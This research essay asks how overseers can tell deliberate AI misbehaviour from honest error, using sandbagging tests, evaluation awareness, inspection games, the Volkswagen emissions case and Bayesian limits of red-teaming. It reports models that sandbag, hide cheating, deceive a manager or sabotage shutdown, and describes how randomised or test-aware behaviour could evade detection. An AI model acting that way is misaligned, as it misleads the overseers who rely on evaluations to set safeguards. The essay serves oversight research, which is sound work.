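| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both had a rate of zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly declined on principle, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly saw no workable way to attack and might do so if it found one. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, since 153 of its 200 runs ended early when the model ran out of room for text. Each model ran every scenario two to five times, so the runs may not be independent. Opus 5.5's 300 clean runs would put its rate below 1% if they were independent, but only below about 3% if repeats of a scenario always turned out alike.

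In Anthropic's scenarios, the rates for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were much higher, at 31% and 33%. Anthropic counted a wider range of harmful actions, and its automated tester actively tried to provoke them. Mythos 5 had a much higher rate than the other Claude models in both sets of scenarios, but neither set gives a rate that would hold in ordinary use.

### Better training or better guessing

A replay can overstate the danger if the model realizes that the systems are simulated, because it may attack only because it thinks nobody can be hurt. The replay can also understate the danger, since a model that realizes its own conduct is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would.

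In 89% of its runs in the 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues had already left it out of their main analysis of the incident for this reason. The newer Claude models raise the opposite concern. Mythos 5 considered that the exercise might be a test of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend) in only 2% of its runs. Its successors did so far more often and attacked far less.

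XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether training or evaluation awareness explains the improvement. On the UK AISI side, Järviniemi and colleagues don't claim that the newer models are only pretending to be aligned, but say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. From reading the transcripts, they think evaluation awareness may explain part of Opus 5.5's good record, because a model that suspects it is being tested generally doesn't attack.

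Anthropic has experimental evidence that training can reduce biased reasoning. It had prepared tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately and that rewarded the model for accepting failure. It left them out of the training for the final version of Mythos 5, partly because it feared they made the model lazy. Anthropic later took a copy of the model from midway through training and continued training it with a wider set of such tasks. The copy's average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased. The released Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1. Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake.

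Both versions started from the same copy, so this is good evidence that the training changed the scores, but it is weaker evidence of why. Anthropic measured the scores in 12 simulated scenarios, run five times each, and a model that had learned to spot such scenarios would also have scored better. The training could have taught the model to show restraint, to recognize tests, or both.

The question is no easier to answer for later models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the company's audit figures. Investigators with access to the model's internal activity judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this made the models behave better or worse, or by how much.

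Comparing runs where a model mentions a test with runs where it doesn't would only partly answer that, since a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. A more direct experiment would weaken the model's internal recognition of the test and replay the same scenarios. If the newer models still declined to attack, training would be the better explanation.

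## Deliberate failure on tests

Repeated wrong answers are better evidence of intent when ignorance can't explain them. The clearest case is a long test with two possible answers to each question. Someone who knows none of the answers should get about half right by guessing, so a score well below half suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them.

If every answer is a guess, the probability of getting k or fewer right out of n is

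P(X ≤ k) = [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of n. With 100 questions, a guesser will get 40 or fewer right about 2.8% of the time, and 35 or fewer about 0.2% of the time. The same percentage score is weaker evidence on a shorter test.

| Questions | Right answers | Chance of scoring this low or lower by guessing |
| --- | --- | --- |
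| 20 | 8 | 25% |
| 50 | 20 | 10% |
| 100 | 40 | 2.8% |
| 200 | 80 | 0.3% |

The calculation needs answers to different questions, not repeated answers to one question. A language model that doesn't know an answer may still pick the same option every time, so getting one question wrong 100 times in a row may be no more surprising than getting it wrong once.

### Feigned memory loss

Forensic psychologists call this method symptom validity testing or forced-choice testing. *Resistance to coaching in forced-choice testing* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2018) traces it to a 1975 paper on faked sensory loss. Psychologists later used it on people who claimed to have forgotten a crime. *Adapting Symptom Validity Testing to Evaluate Suspicious Complaints of Amnesia* (1995) describes three such people, two of them defendants whose fitness to stand trial was in question. In each case the examiner concluded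 that the person remembered what they claimed to have forgotten, but not all three were classified as malingerers, people who fake an illness for gain.

*Symptom validity testing of feigned amnesia for a mock crime* (2004) reports an experiment in which 39 students committed a pretend crime and then claimed to remember nothing about it. They answered 25 two-choice questions about the crime, mixed with 25 bogus questions meant to make it harder to aim for an average score. 59% of the students scored below chance. *Symptom validity testing of feigned dissociative disorder* reports a smaller experiment in which 20 students answered 15 questions and 40% scored below chance.

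Many feigners therefore pass. Orthey and colleagues report that such tests typically clear about 95% of innocent people but catch only 40% to 65% of liars. In their earlier work, about 45% of guilty participants avoided the correct answers, while about 50% tried to score near chance. Warning people makes them more likely to aim for chance. In a 2008 experiment that they cite, the test caught 58% of liars who didn't know how it worked and none of those who did.

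A simple model shows how much avoidance the test requires. Suppose a suspect knows a share s of the answers, deliberately misses a share a of those, and guesses the rest. The expected score is

s(1 − a) + (1 − s)/2

which is below one half only if a is more than one half. A suspect who knows 80% of the answers and misses half of those on purpose will score 50% on average, exactly like someone who knows nothing.

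The order of the answers can still reveal such a suspect. People who try to answer at random switch between options about 60% of the time, instead of the 50% expected by chance. Orthey and colleagues used this in a 20-question test of 104 students, half of whom had explored a terrorist's apartment in virtual reality. The correct answer changed sides on the screen with every question. Innocent students could only mix left and right, so their frequent switching tended to produce runs of correct or incorrect answers. Guilty students who knew about the test tended to alternate between correct and incorrect answers. The number of these alternations distinguished them from innocent students, although their scores did not.

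*A Retrospective Analysis of Rates of Malingering in a Forensic Psychiatry Practice* (2025) still describes below-chance scores as the best determinant of malingering, but examiners don't rely on them alone. *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests* (Greve, Binder and Bianchini, 2009) compared three tests taken by 1,032 people with claims such as brain injury or chronic pain, and found that using several tests produced more below-chance results than using one.

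Other tests compare a person's score with those of real patients instead of with chance. In the Test of Memory Malingering, a person looks at 50 drawings and then picks each one out of a pair. Patients with memory disorders usually do well, so a score below 45 is suspicious even if it is well above the 25 or so expected from guessing. This catches milder feigning, but only because psychologists already know how real patients perform.

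### Models told to fail

A language model is sandbagging when it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Developers use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a model that sandbags could be released with too few.

The first demonstrations, in 2024, relied heavily on instructions. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) write in *Lessons from a Chimp* that the paper that coined the term "sandbagging" told a model to answer wrongly if a correct answer might provide dangerous information. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) used a prompt that told models to get "the vast majority of these questions incorrect". A third experiment used less direct instructions. It gave the model the goal of advancing mathematical research and warned that it wouldn't be deployed if it got more than half the answers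 right. The model scored lower than without this warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

Summerfield and colleagues distinguish the ability to do something from the tendency to do it. A model that fails when told to fail has shown only the ability. The mathematics experiment is stronger evidence of a tendency, but the prompt still supplied both the goal and the threat.

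### Low scores and favorite letters

Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tried the forensic method on three small models. Each model answered 500 questions in each of four subjects, with ten options per question, so guessing would score 10%. When Cacioli told the models to underperform deliberately, none of the 12 scores was below chance, and the lowest was 15.6%.

On about a third of the questions, Cacioli also told the models to pick the answer they thought least likely to be correct.

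| Model | Ordinary instructions | Told to underperform | Told to pick the least likely answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 54.6% | 54.8% | 2.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 52.2% | 51.2% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 49.2% | 30.0% | 24.7% |

Qwen and Phi could evidently avoid answers they knew, but mostly ignored the instruction to underperform. Llama followed it, but its accuracy stayed well above the 10% expected from guessing. This is less surprising given that each question had ten options. To score below chance, a model has to miss more than 90% of the answers it knows when there are ten options, compared with more than half when there are two. Llama missed between 35% and 70% of the questions it had answered correctly under ordinary instructions.

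Llama had also begun to favor options E and F. In a follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Cacioli rotated the options so that different answers appeared under each letter. When told to underperform, Llama chose E for about half of the 2,000 questions in either order. It was right 72% of the time when the correct answer was at E and 4% when it was at A.

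The 4% arose because Llama very rarely chose A, though it could be mistaken for avoidance of known answers. If most of a test's correct answers were at A, a model with this habit could score below chance without knowing any of them. A tester therefore has to spread the correct answers evenly across the positions before drawing conclusions from the score.

Repeated sampling confirmed the preference for certain letters. Cacioli drew five answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7. The most common answer to a question accounted for only 47% of the draws on average, though E and F remained the most popular letters overall. An overseer with a record of the model's normal answers could spot such a change even if the model didn't score below chance. But only one of the three models showed the change clearly, and nobody knows how often other kinds of pressure would cause it in an honest model.

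### The same question in two settings

A model's score can also be suspicious if it depends on something that shouldn't affect what the model knows. *Systematic Sandbagging Evaluations on Claude 3.5 Sonnet* tested 1,011 versions of a prompt describing the consequences of a high score. When the prompt also encouraged the model to reason toward a goal, the lowest accuracies, 18% to 24%, came with consequences that limited the model's autonomy or capabilities, and the highest, 96% to 97%, came with promises of improvements. Comparing the extremes of so many versions exaggerates the gap, but ignorance of the subject wouldn't explain why the scores varied with the stated consequences.

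*Playing Dumb* presents 200 questions about hazardous biology in two forms, one written like an exam and one like a casual message, without stating any consequences. Three models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, were instructed to answer wrongly if a question looked like a developer's pre-release test. Their accuracy was at least 50% lower on the exam versions. Without those instructions, the wording made almost no difference.

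That control is important because formal wording might have made the questions harder for an honest model. But in a real investigation, the overseer has no copy of the model that is known to be trying its best. The method also fails if the model recognizes the casual questions as a test, because it could then do equally badly on both versions.

Repeating the whole test might expose a model that sandbags only some of the time. *White Box Control at UK AISI* points out that effective sandbagging requires a plausible drop in performance that is consistent across several runs. Scores that jump between two levels would therefore deserve a closer look, but a careful sandbagger and an honest weak model would both produce steady low scores. UK AISI searched its past test runs for overt signs of sandbagging and found none, though it did find some evaluation awareness and soft refusals.

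*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a blind exercise in which testers were given five models, two of them trained to underperform under certain conditions. The testers relied mainly on transcripts and prompt changes, and they classified only one model correctly. They suspected all three honest models and were willing to deploy only one model, which was a sandbagger. Comparing scores was especially misleading on tic-tac-toe, where a small, honest reference model scored 97% and larger models did worse for reasons unrelated to sandbagging.

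The testers then trained some of the models on correct answers, which raised their total to two out of five. Later analysis found that training on a single correct example from the same test restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. But this training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement doesn't prove that the model had been holding back. The training is still useful to a developer who mainly wants to know what the model can do.

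Developers also check test transcripts for sandbagging. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a grader model checked 800 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities and rated none above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. This suggests that the models weren't openly planning to fail, but the grader could miss a model that fails plausibly and never mentions a plan.

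### What a low score leaves open

Even a calculation that rules out guessing doesn't give the probability that someone is lying. Jelicic (2018), in *Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia*, describes a man who said he couldn't remember stabbing his girlfriend. He got 14 of 20 two-choice questions wrong, and a guesser would do that badly just under 6% of the time. Jelicic mistakenly concluded from this that there was a less than 6% chance that the man's amnesia was genuine.

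This confuses the chance that someone with genuine amnesia would score this low with the chance that someone who scores this low has genuine amnesia. Suppose half of all feigners would score this low. If half of such amnesia claims are false, a person with this score has about a 10% chance of being genuine. If only one claim in ten is false, the chance is about 51%. The test result alone was therefore much weaker evidence of feigning than it seems from the 6% figure. Jelicic had other evidence, including a high score on a questionnaire about implausible symptoms, and the court also rejected the man's claim.

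The calculation also assumes that an honest person would be guessing, but people who hold a false belief don't guess. Most people wrongly think that Los Angeles is farther west than Reno and that New York is farther north than Rome. On 100 questions of this kind, an honest person could easily score 20. A language model that has learned common misconceptions could do the same, and it might repeat its wrong answers on every draw.

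Forensic psychologists guard against this by testing the questions on people who can't know the answers. In the stabbing case, ten psychologists picked the more plausible answer to each of 25 questions, and the examiner dropped five whose options weren't equally plausible. Orthey and colleagues required that neither option attract more than 70% of innocent participants. A similar check is harder for a language model, because another model that lacks the relevant knowledge may not share its misconceptions.

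The tester therefore needs separate evidence that the model knows the answers. *Propensities Please* (2026) notes that testers have to measure sandbagging against what a model can do, which they may not know. They can ask the model the same question under ordinary conditions and under test conditions, but a single correct answer is weak evidence of knowledge. If a model gets a question right 60% of the time in both conditions and is asked once in each, it will be right under ordinary conditions and wrong under test conditions 24% of the time by chance.

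Repeated sampling can remove most of that doubt. If a model's accuracy were the same under ordinary and test conditions, the chance of it being right in all ten ordinary draws and wrong in all ten test draws would be less than one in a million. An overseer who sees this result knows that the conditions changed the answers, but still has to find out whether the model was avoiding the right answer or, for example, was confused by the test instructions.

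A model can choose a lower score for a good reason. Anthropic checked 1,000 transcripts from an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and researchers reviewed 20 that a grader had flagged. In four, the model had found a way to cheat and declined to use it, sometimes scoring zero as a result. The researchers saw possible sandbagging in only one. In that transcript, the model had found the hidden answers to a prediction task and could have submitted predictions with almost no error, but it chose less accurate ones because a near-perfect result might look suspicious. According to its own reasoning, it was trying to hide its cheating rather than its capability.

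A good score doesn't rule out that a model intended to fail. In coding tests for *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), models wrote in their chains of thought that they intended to underperform, but then produced correct code.

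## Does repetition tell a deliberate act from an honest mistake?

A reader of the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, asked how to tell a model that misrepresents its work from one that can't assess it accurately. Resampling seems to offer an answer, because accidents should vary from draw to draw, while a plan should produce the same act every time. If an agent deletes the log in every draw, it presumably meant to, and if it does so once in fifty draws, that was presumably an accident.

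This argument is partly right, and an example with made-up numbers shows how far it goes. Suppose an overseer initially thinks a deletion is 70% likely to be a stochastic error, 25% likely to be a systematic error, and 5% likely to be strategic misbehavior. The overseer then draws ten fresh samples. If the deletion was a stochastic error, each sample has a 5% chance (θ) of repeating it. If it was a systematic error, there is an 80% chance that all ten samples repeat it and a 5% chance that none do. For strategic misbehavior, those chances are 50% and 30%.

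| Cause | Before resampling | If all ten samples are bad | If none are bad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stochastic error | 70% | 0% | 94% |
| Systematic error | 25% | 89% | 3% |
| Strategic misbehavior | 5% | 11% | 3% |

Ten bad samples double the probability of strategic misbehavior, but only because they rule out a stochastic error. They also raise the odds of a systematic error over a strategic act from 5:1 to 8:1, because the honest mistake was more likely to repeat than the deliberate act. Ten clean samples are only weak evidence against strategic misbehavior. These results assume that honest mistakes often recur and that deliberate acts sometimes don't.

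### Honest mistakes that recur

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) imagines a machine that flips two coins. The first decides whether it will trade on insider information, and the second decides whether it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the machine outputs that it will trade and won't admit it. This looks like deceit, but the second flip doesn't depend on the first or on what the user will believe.

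If each coin is weighted to give the dishonest result 90% of the time, the machine will produce the deceitful combination in 81% of trials, even though it has no purpose. Training can weight a language model's outputs in a similar way. Repetition therefore shows that something about the model and the input makes the act likely, but it doesn't show what.

Researchers reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even when the prompt told them to allow the shutdown, and described this as self-preservation. A later investigation traced much of the behavior to ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish the task, according to *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), a critique of research that describes AI failures in human terms. More samples from the original prompt would not have revealed this, because every run would have used the same ambiguous instructions.

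Gupta and colleagues list four processes that can produce the same surface behavior: following unclear instructions, playing a role, applying a habit that training rewarded, such as "finish the task", and pursuing a real internal goal. Any of these could recur reliably.

Rewording the question removes some of the ambiguity but may not expose a lie. A liar may find it easy to keep giving the same false answer if it is a natural mistake or something most experts wrongly believe. If the people who rated a model's answers during training shared the mistake, the model may have learned to repeat it even if it could have worked out the truth. Its answers would then agree under every wording, as they would if it didn't know better. By contrast, ignorance alone doesn't explain a score far below chance on a test with balanced options.

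The judge can also make a behavior look more or less common than it is. When Gupta and colleagues scored one set of model outputs with different judges and cutoffs, the share they counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

### Deliberate acts that vary

Someone who breaks rules on purpose may have good reason not to do it every time. Game theorists study such cases as inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party is following the rules. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) mentions arms control, tax audits and fare evasion as applications.

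Suppose an inspector loses 1 for each inspection and 10 for each missed violation. An inspection always catches and stops a violation. The violator gains 1 by getting away with a violation and loses 9 if caught.

| Inspector's choice | Other party obeys | Other party violates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspect | Inspector −1, other party 0 | Inspector −1, other party −9 |
| Don't inspect | Inspector 0, other party 0 | Inspector −10, other party +1 |

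The only stable outcome is for both sides to choose at random. If the other party always obeys, the inspector saves money by never inspecting, and then violating is the better choice. If the other party always violates, the inspector will always inspect, and then obeying is better.

The probabilities follow from making each side indifferent between its two choices. If the other party violates with probability q, skipping an inspection costs the inspector 10q on average, and inspecting costs 1. These are equal when q is 0.1. If the inspector inspects with probability p, violating brings an average of

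(1 − p) × 1 − p × 9 = 1 − 10p

and obeying brings 0. These are equal when p is also 0.1.

Over 20 rounds, this violator will break the rules about twice, and there is a 12% chance of no violations. The same probabilities apply to an honest bookkeeper who makes a mistake 10% of the time, so more rounds under the same conditions can't tell the two apart.

The violation rate is also a poor measure of how strong the violator's motive is. In this game, it equals the inspector's loss from carrying out an inspection divided by the inspector's loss from missing a violation. Raising the violator's loss from 9 to 99 leaves the violation rate at 10%, and the inspector responds by inspecting only 1% of the time.

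If the inspector announces a commitment to inspect 11% of the time, the same violator obeys, because violating would lose them 0.1 on average. The inspector's average loss falls from 1 to 0.11. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) call this leadership in *Inspection games*, a survey of the field. The honest bookkeeper's slips might continue at 10% after the same announcement, which would help distinguish the two, though not conclusively, since a careless bookkeeper may also take more care when someone is checking.

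Deliberate conduct can also vary over time. Suppose an inspector can inspect only once in four weeks, and the other party intends a single violation and would gain as much by succeeding as it would lose by being caught. By von Stengel's formulas, the chance of a violation is 20% in the first week. As long as neither side has acted, it rises to 25% in the second week and 33% in the third, then drops to zero in the fourth, when the inspector is sure to inspect. If the inspector uses the inspection early and finds nothing, the violation is certain to follow. An observer who didn't know about the inspections would see no fixed policy, even though the violator's aim never changed.

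### Can language models act at random on purpose?

To play the inspection game well, a model would have to work out a probability for each action, then take the action that often across separate runs. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) found in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* that models do this badly without help. In one experiment, they told three of Google's Gemini models to choose one of four servers to inspect, giving each server an equal chance so that an attacker couldn't exploit a pattern. They repeated the request in 1,024 separate calls.

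If every server were equally likely to be inspected, an attacker who picks one server would succeed 75% of the time. Against the Gemini models, an attacker who knew their habits would succeed 96.6% to 99.9% of the time. The least protected server therefore received 0.1% to 3.4% of the inspections, instead of 25%.

Gu and colleagues tested four Gemini and Qwen models that understood the task but couldn't do it. When asked for random digits from 0 to 9, the models gave results so uneven that, according to statistical tests, a fair source would have almost no chance of producing them. Changing the temperature didn't solve the problem. The order of the options also affected the models' choices. When asked to choose among five game controls, models favored "up" if the list began with "left, right", but favored "left" and "right" if it began with "up, down".

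Later training may be partly responsible. With its reasoning turned off, Qwen3-8B gave one digit a probability of 66% and a second digit 31%. The base version, which had only been trained to predict text, gave every digit a probability between 5% and 14%.

These results give some support to the argument from recurrence. A model trying to break a rule one time in ten might break it in nearly every run on one input and in almost none on another. Its behavior would then look consistent across repeated samples from a single input, even if it looked irregular across many inputs.

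But the experiments tested only models that were asked to be random, not models trying to hide misbehavior. Larger models also produced the right frequencies when the prompt supplied a random number, so an agent with a source of randomness in its environment may not have this weakness. A deliberate act can also vary between samples even if the model doesn't try to randomize, because the decoder samples the reasoning that leads to the act.

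Shkolnikov argues that if a model scores a truthful answer highest but the decoder happens to draw a false one, nobody should treat the falsehood as the model's preference. That is sensible for an ordinary slip, but it would excuse the deliberate violations in the inspection game. The violator there obeys 90% of the time, so obeying is always its most likely action, and a rule that looks only at the most likely action would attribute all its violations to chance.

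### A car that passed every test

Behavior can also depend on a condition that stays the same every time a test is repeated. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles of model years 2009 to 2016 in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during those tests. In normal driving, the vehicles emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's summary, *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

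Researchers at West Virginia University gathered the evidence that led to the discovery. They fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on five routes in California (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). Two of the cars also went through the standard laboratory cycle. The report doesn't name the makes, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirms that the two with high emissions were Volkswagens.

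| Car | Nitrogen oxides in the laboratory | On the road |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First Volkswagen | 0.022 ± 0.006 g/km (2 repeats) | 15 to 35 times the standard |
| Second Volkswagen | 0.016 ± 0.002 g/km (3 repeats) | 5 to 20 times the standard |

The standard is about 0.043 g/km, so both cars passed easily in the laboratory, and the repeats agreed closely. Fifty more repeats would presumably have agreed too, because the software was responding to the test itself. The repeats reliably measured how the cars behaved in the laboratory, but they gave no information about how they behaved on the road.

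The road results didn't prove cheating on their own. Thompson and colleagues had checked the cars for fault codes and found none, and the engines were already warm, so a cold engine couldn't explain the excess. One Volkswagen emitted up to 90% more while cleaning its soot filter, far too little to explain a factor of 15. But the third car, a BMW X5 according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, met the standard on most routes and exceeded it about tenfold in hilly driving. The second Volkswagen met the standard on some flat stretches of highway with cruise control on. Emissions vary with driving conditions for ordinary mechanical reasons, so a gap between laboratory and road results has more than one possible cause.

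The software's inputs were much stronger evidence of intent. It used steering wheel position, speed, running time and air pressure, which "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure", according to the EPA's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American. An engine might need weaker pollution controls on a steep hill, but there is no mechanical reason for its software to detect the government's test.

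Other evidence came from people and documents. *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, a statement by California's air regulator (CARB), reports that Volkswagen admitted to the software in September 2015, after the regulators demanded an explanation. The Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* reports that the company later agreed to plead guilty to charges including misleading regulators and destroying documents.

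In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues also analyzed 926 versions of the engine software and found potential cheating code in 406. They argue that such code is nearly impossible to discover by testing a car's outward behavior.

An overseer can copy part of this investigation by sampling a model both in tests and in ordinary use and comparing the rates. The rest is harder to copy. The intent in the Volkswagen case belonged to people, who left documents and could admit what they had done. If training produces a model that behaves differently in tests, its developers may not have wanted this or known about it. The model's weights also lack the kind of technical documentation that Contag and colleagues used to interpret the engine code.

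### What one confession is worth

Even a model that lies very consistently might occasionally tell the truth, so some people argue that lying 100% of the time is a different kind of problem from lying 99% of the time. An overseer can catch a model that lies 99% of the time by asking many copies, raising the temperature or rewording the question until one answer is truthful. These methods fail only if the model lies every time.

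Resampling may not tell a schemer from an honest model, because models can confess falsely, as human suspects sometimes do when an interrogator keeps asking loaded questions. If a schemer admits to scheming in 1% of draws and an honest model falsely admits to it at the same rate, each has a 63% chance of confessing at least once in 100 draws, so a confession doesn't help distinguish them.

The objection is correct if the two rates are equal, but they may differ. If honest models confess falsely in only one draw in 10,000, an honest model has about a 1% chance of confessing at least once in 100 draws, and the schemer is about 63 times as likely to do so. The overseer needs to measure how often honest models confess when asked the same question, using models whose honesty is already well established.

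A model may also make up its confession. Shkolnikov describes a game in which a model says it has secretly chosen a number from 1 to 10 and names the number several turns later. Suppose researchers run the game many times at temperature zero, so that every run is identical until the model names its number, and sample only that answer at random. If the answers differ, the model can't have settled on a number beforehand. Similarly, an agent that says why it deleted a log may be making up the reason as it answers. A confession is more useful if it includes something the overseer can check, such as the name of a second deleted file that nobody had missed.

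### How much behavioral tests can settle

Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* addresses a broader version of the problem. In behavioral red-teaming, a developer searches for inputs that make a model do something very bad, then uses the worst results to judge whether the model is scheming. The essay argues that this could provide strong evidence that a model is scheming but probably can't provide strong evidence that it isn't.

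The argument uses Bayes factors, which here measure how many times more likely a result is if the model isn't scheming than if it is. The essay imagines a developer who wants to block 95% of scheming models but only 10% of non-scheming ones. A non-scheming model would then pass 90% of the time and a scheming model 5% of the time, so passing would have a Bayes factor of 18, which the essay rounds to about 20. A test that is right 90% of the time for both kinds of model has a factor of only 9.

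If the developer starts with a 20% suspicion that the model is scheming, a passing result has these effects.

| Bayes factor | Probability of scheming after a pass |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 11% |
| 9 | 2.7% |
| 20 | 1.2% |

Redwood Research considers a factor of 2 plausible and a factor of 10 very hard to reach, because most results are ambiguous. If the search finds nothing, the developer may not have searched hard enough. If it finds code with an obvious security flaw, the model may have made an honest mistake, since models sometimes make inexplicable ones. If it finds something terrible after a long automated search, it may have found an input that would confuse any model. More samples would show how often the flaw recurs, but not whether it was deliberate.

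Good behavior in a test is weak evidence because a scheming model might also behave well there. Tests can also miss rare behavior because they are small. According to the essay, a developer could probably afford to test a model on about 0.1% as many inputs as it will meet after release, which gives only about a 1% chance of including a behavior that will occur ten times in use. Bad behavior can be much stronger evidence. If a model took a series of carefully chosen, incriminating actions as soon as it seemed to have a chance to escape, an honest mistake would be a poor explanation.

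The threshold of 20 applies to a developer who relies on this one kind of test to decide on a release. Three weaker tests with a factor of 3 each would give a combined factor of 27, but only if the tests fail independently. They may not, because a model that recognizes one test may recognize the others.

Tom Davidson is more optimistic. He argues that if weak schemers behave well to avoid suspicion, developers can use them for a lot of useful work, including building better behavioral tests and tools for examining the next generation of models. A newer model would then have to be much more capable than its predecessors to defeat, on its first attempt, tests they had spent a long time designing. This is a good reason to expect better evidence in the future, but it depends on the weaker models doing that work properly and doesn't help a developer interpret an ambiguous result today.

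Evidence from inside a model might help distinguish a deliberate act from an honest mistake, but Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that such evidence is unlikely to persuade other people unless bad behavior accompanies it. Researchers can combine the two. If they find an internal pattern that suggests concealment, they can use it to predict an input on which the model will misbehave, then sample the model on that input. Outsiders would find a correct prediction easier to assess than the internal pattern.

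### Changing what the model stands to gain

An overseer is more likely to tell a systematic error from a strategic act by changing what the act would achieve. Shkolnikov proposes this for a simulated stock trader that has to report whether it used insider information. A false denial would protect the trader's gains, while a false admission would bring it no benefit. A model that is merely unreliable might make both errors, but one that lies for advantage should mostly make false denials.

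In experiments on two families of open models, Shkolnikov found that some behavior that looked deceptive did not come from a deceptive mechanism. Changing the experiments in other ways gave direct evidence that a model's preference for a false answer can depend on what the other party knows.

The same approach would work for the deleted log. The overseer can change whether the log records the agent's misuse of a password, and whether a second copy exists where the agent can't reach it. These made-up rates show what two explanations might predict.

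| Contents of the log | Second copy | Deletions if the agent thinks old logs are disposable | Deletions if the agent is hiding the misuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Password misuse | No | 60% | 60% |
| Password misuse | Yes | 75% | 10% |
| Routine events | No | 60% | 5% |
| Routine events | Yes | 75% | 10% |

The first row is the original incident, where resampling can't separate the explanations no matter how many samples the overseer draws. The second row separates them well because the rates move in opposite directions. A backup makes deletion safer for an agent that only wants disk space, but pointless for one that wants to destroy evidence. With 100 samples per row, chance would typically shift each rate by at most about five points.

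An edit that mentions a password might also make the agent more cautious in general, or lead it to realize that it is in a test. The overseer can check for this by adding an equally alarming detail that has nothing to do with the log. Some behavior may also be neither a simple error nor a plan to deceive. In the replays of the 2026 incidents, for example, Mythos 5 seemed to reach whatever conclusion let it continue its task.

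Results like these also need to be compared with what would be expected without cheating. The ICCT, the nonprofit that commissioned the West Virginia tests, later made this comparison for diesel cars in Europe. It used expected engine behavior and test data from other groups of vehicles to set thresholds above which a cheating device was likely or almost certain. Emissions were suspicious by these thresholds in 77% to 100% of the tests and vehicle averages it examined.

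Comparable baselines for language models are rare, and they can be surprisingly high. Training a model on narrow, harmful material can make it misbehave more widely. Gupta and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on harmless data instead, and a judge still marked 5.9% of its coherent answers as misaligned after training on unpopular artistic tastes and 4.5% after training on toilet-related themes. An overseer who found a 6% rate after suspicious training would therefore have little reason to attribute it to a harmful goal.

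Measurements of a model's internal activity need the same kind of check. Gupta and colleagues tested two probes, simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in a model's activations, on text that contained no deception. The probes raised false alarms, possibly because they were reacting to things that often accompany deception, such as high stakes or a villainous character. If altering the internal signal changed the false answers, that would be stronger evidence than finding the two together.

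Even if we proved that a model misleads people when it benefits from doing so, we still wouldn't know where the aim came from. Shkolnikov compares some experiments to handing a person a misleading script and telling them to read it aloud. In a well-known test, GPT-4 played a stock trader under pressure, used an insider tip and then hid this from its manager. The prompt didn't tell it to lie, but it supplied the role, the pressure and the opportunity, and changing the instructions changed how often it made the trade. The manager would have been misled whether the aim came from the prompt or from training, but the source affects how a developer can fix the problem. A new prompt may remove an aim that the old prompt supplied, while one that the model learned in training is likely to reappear under other prompts.
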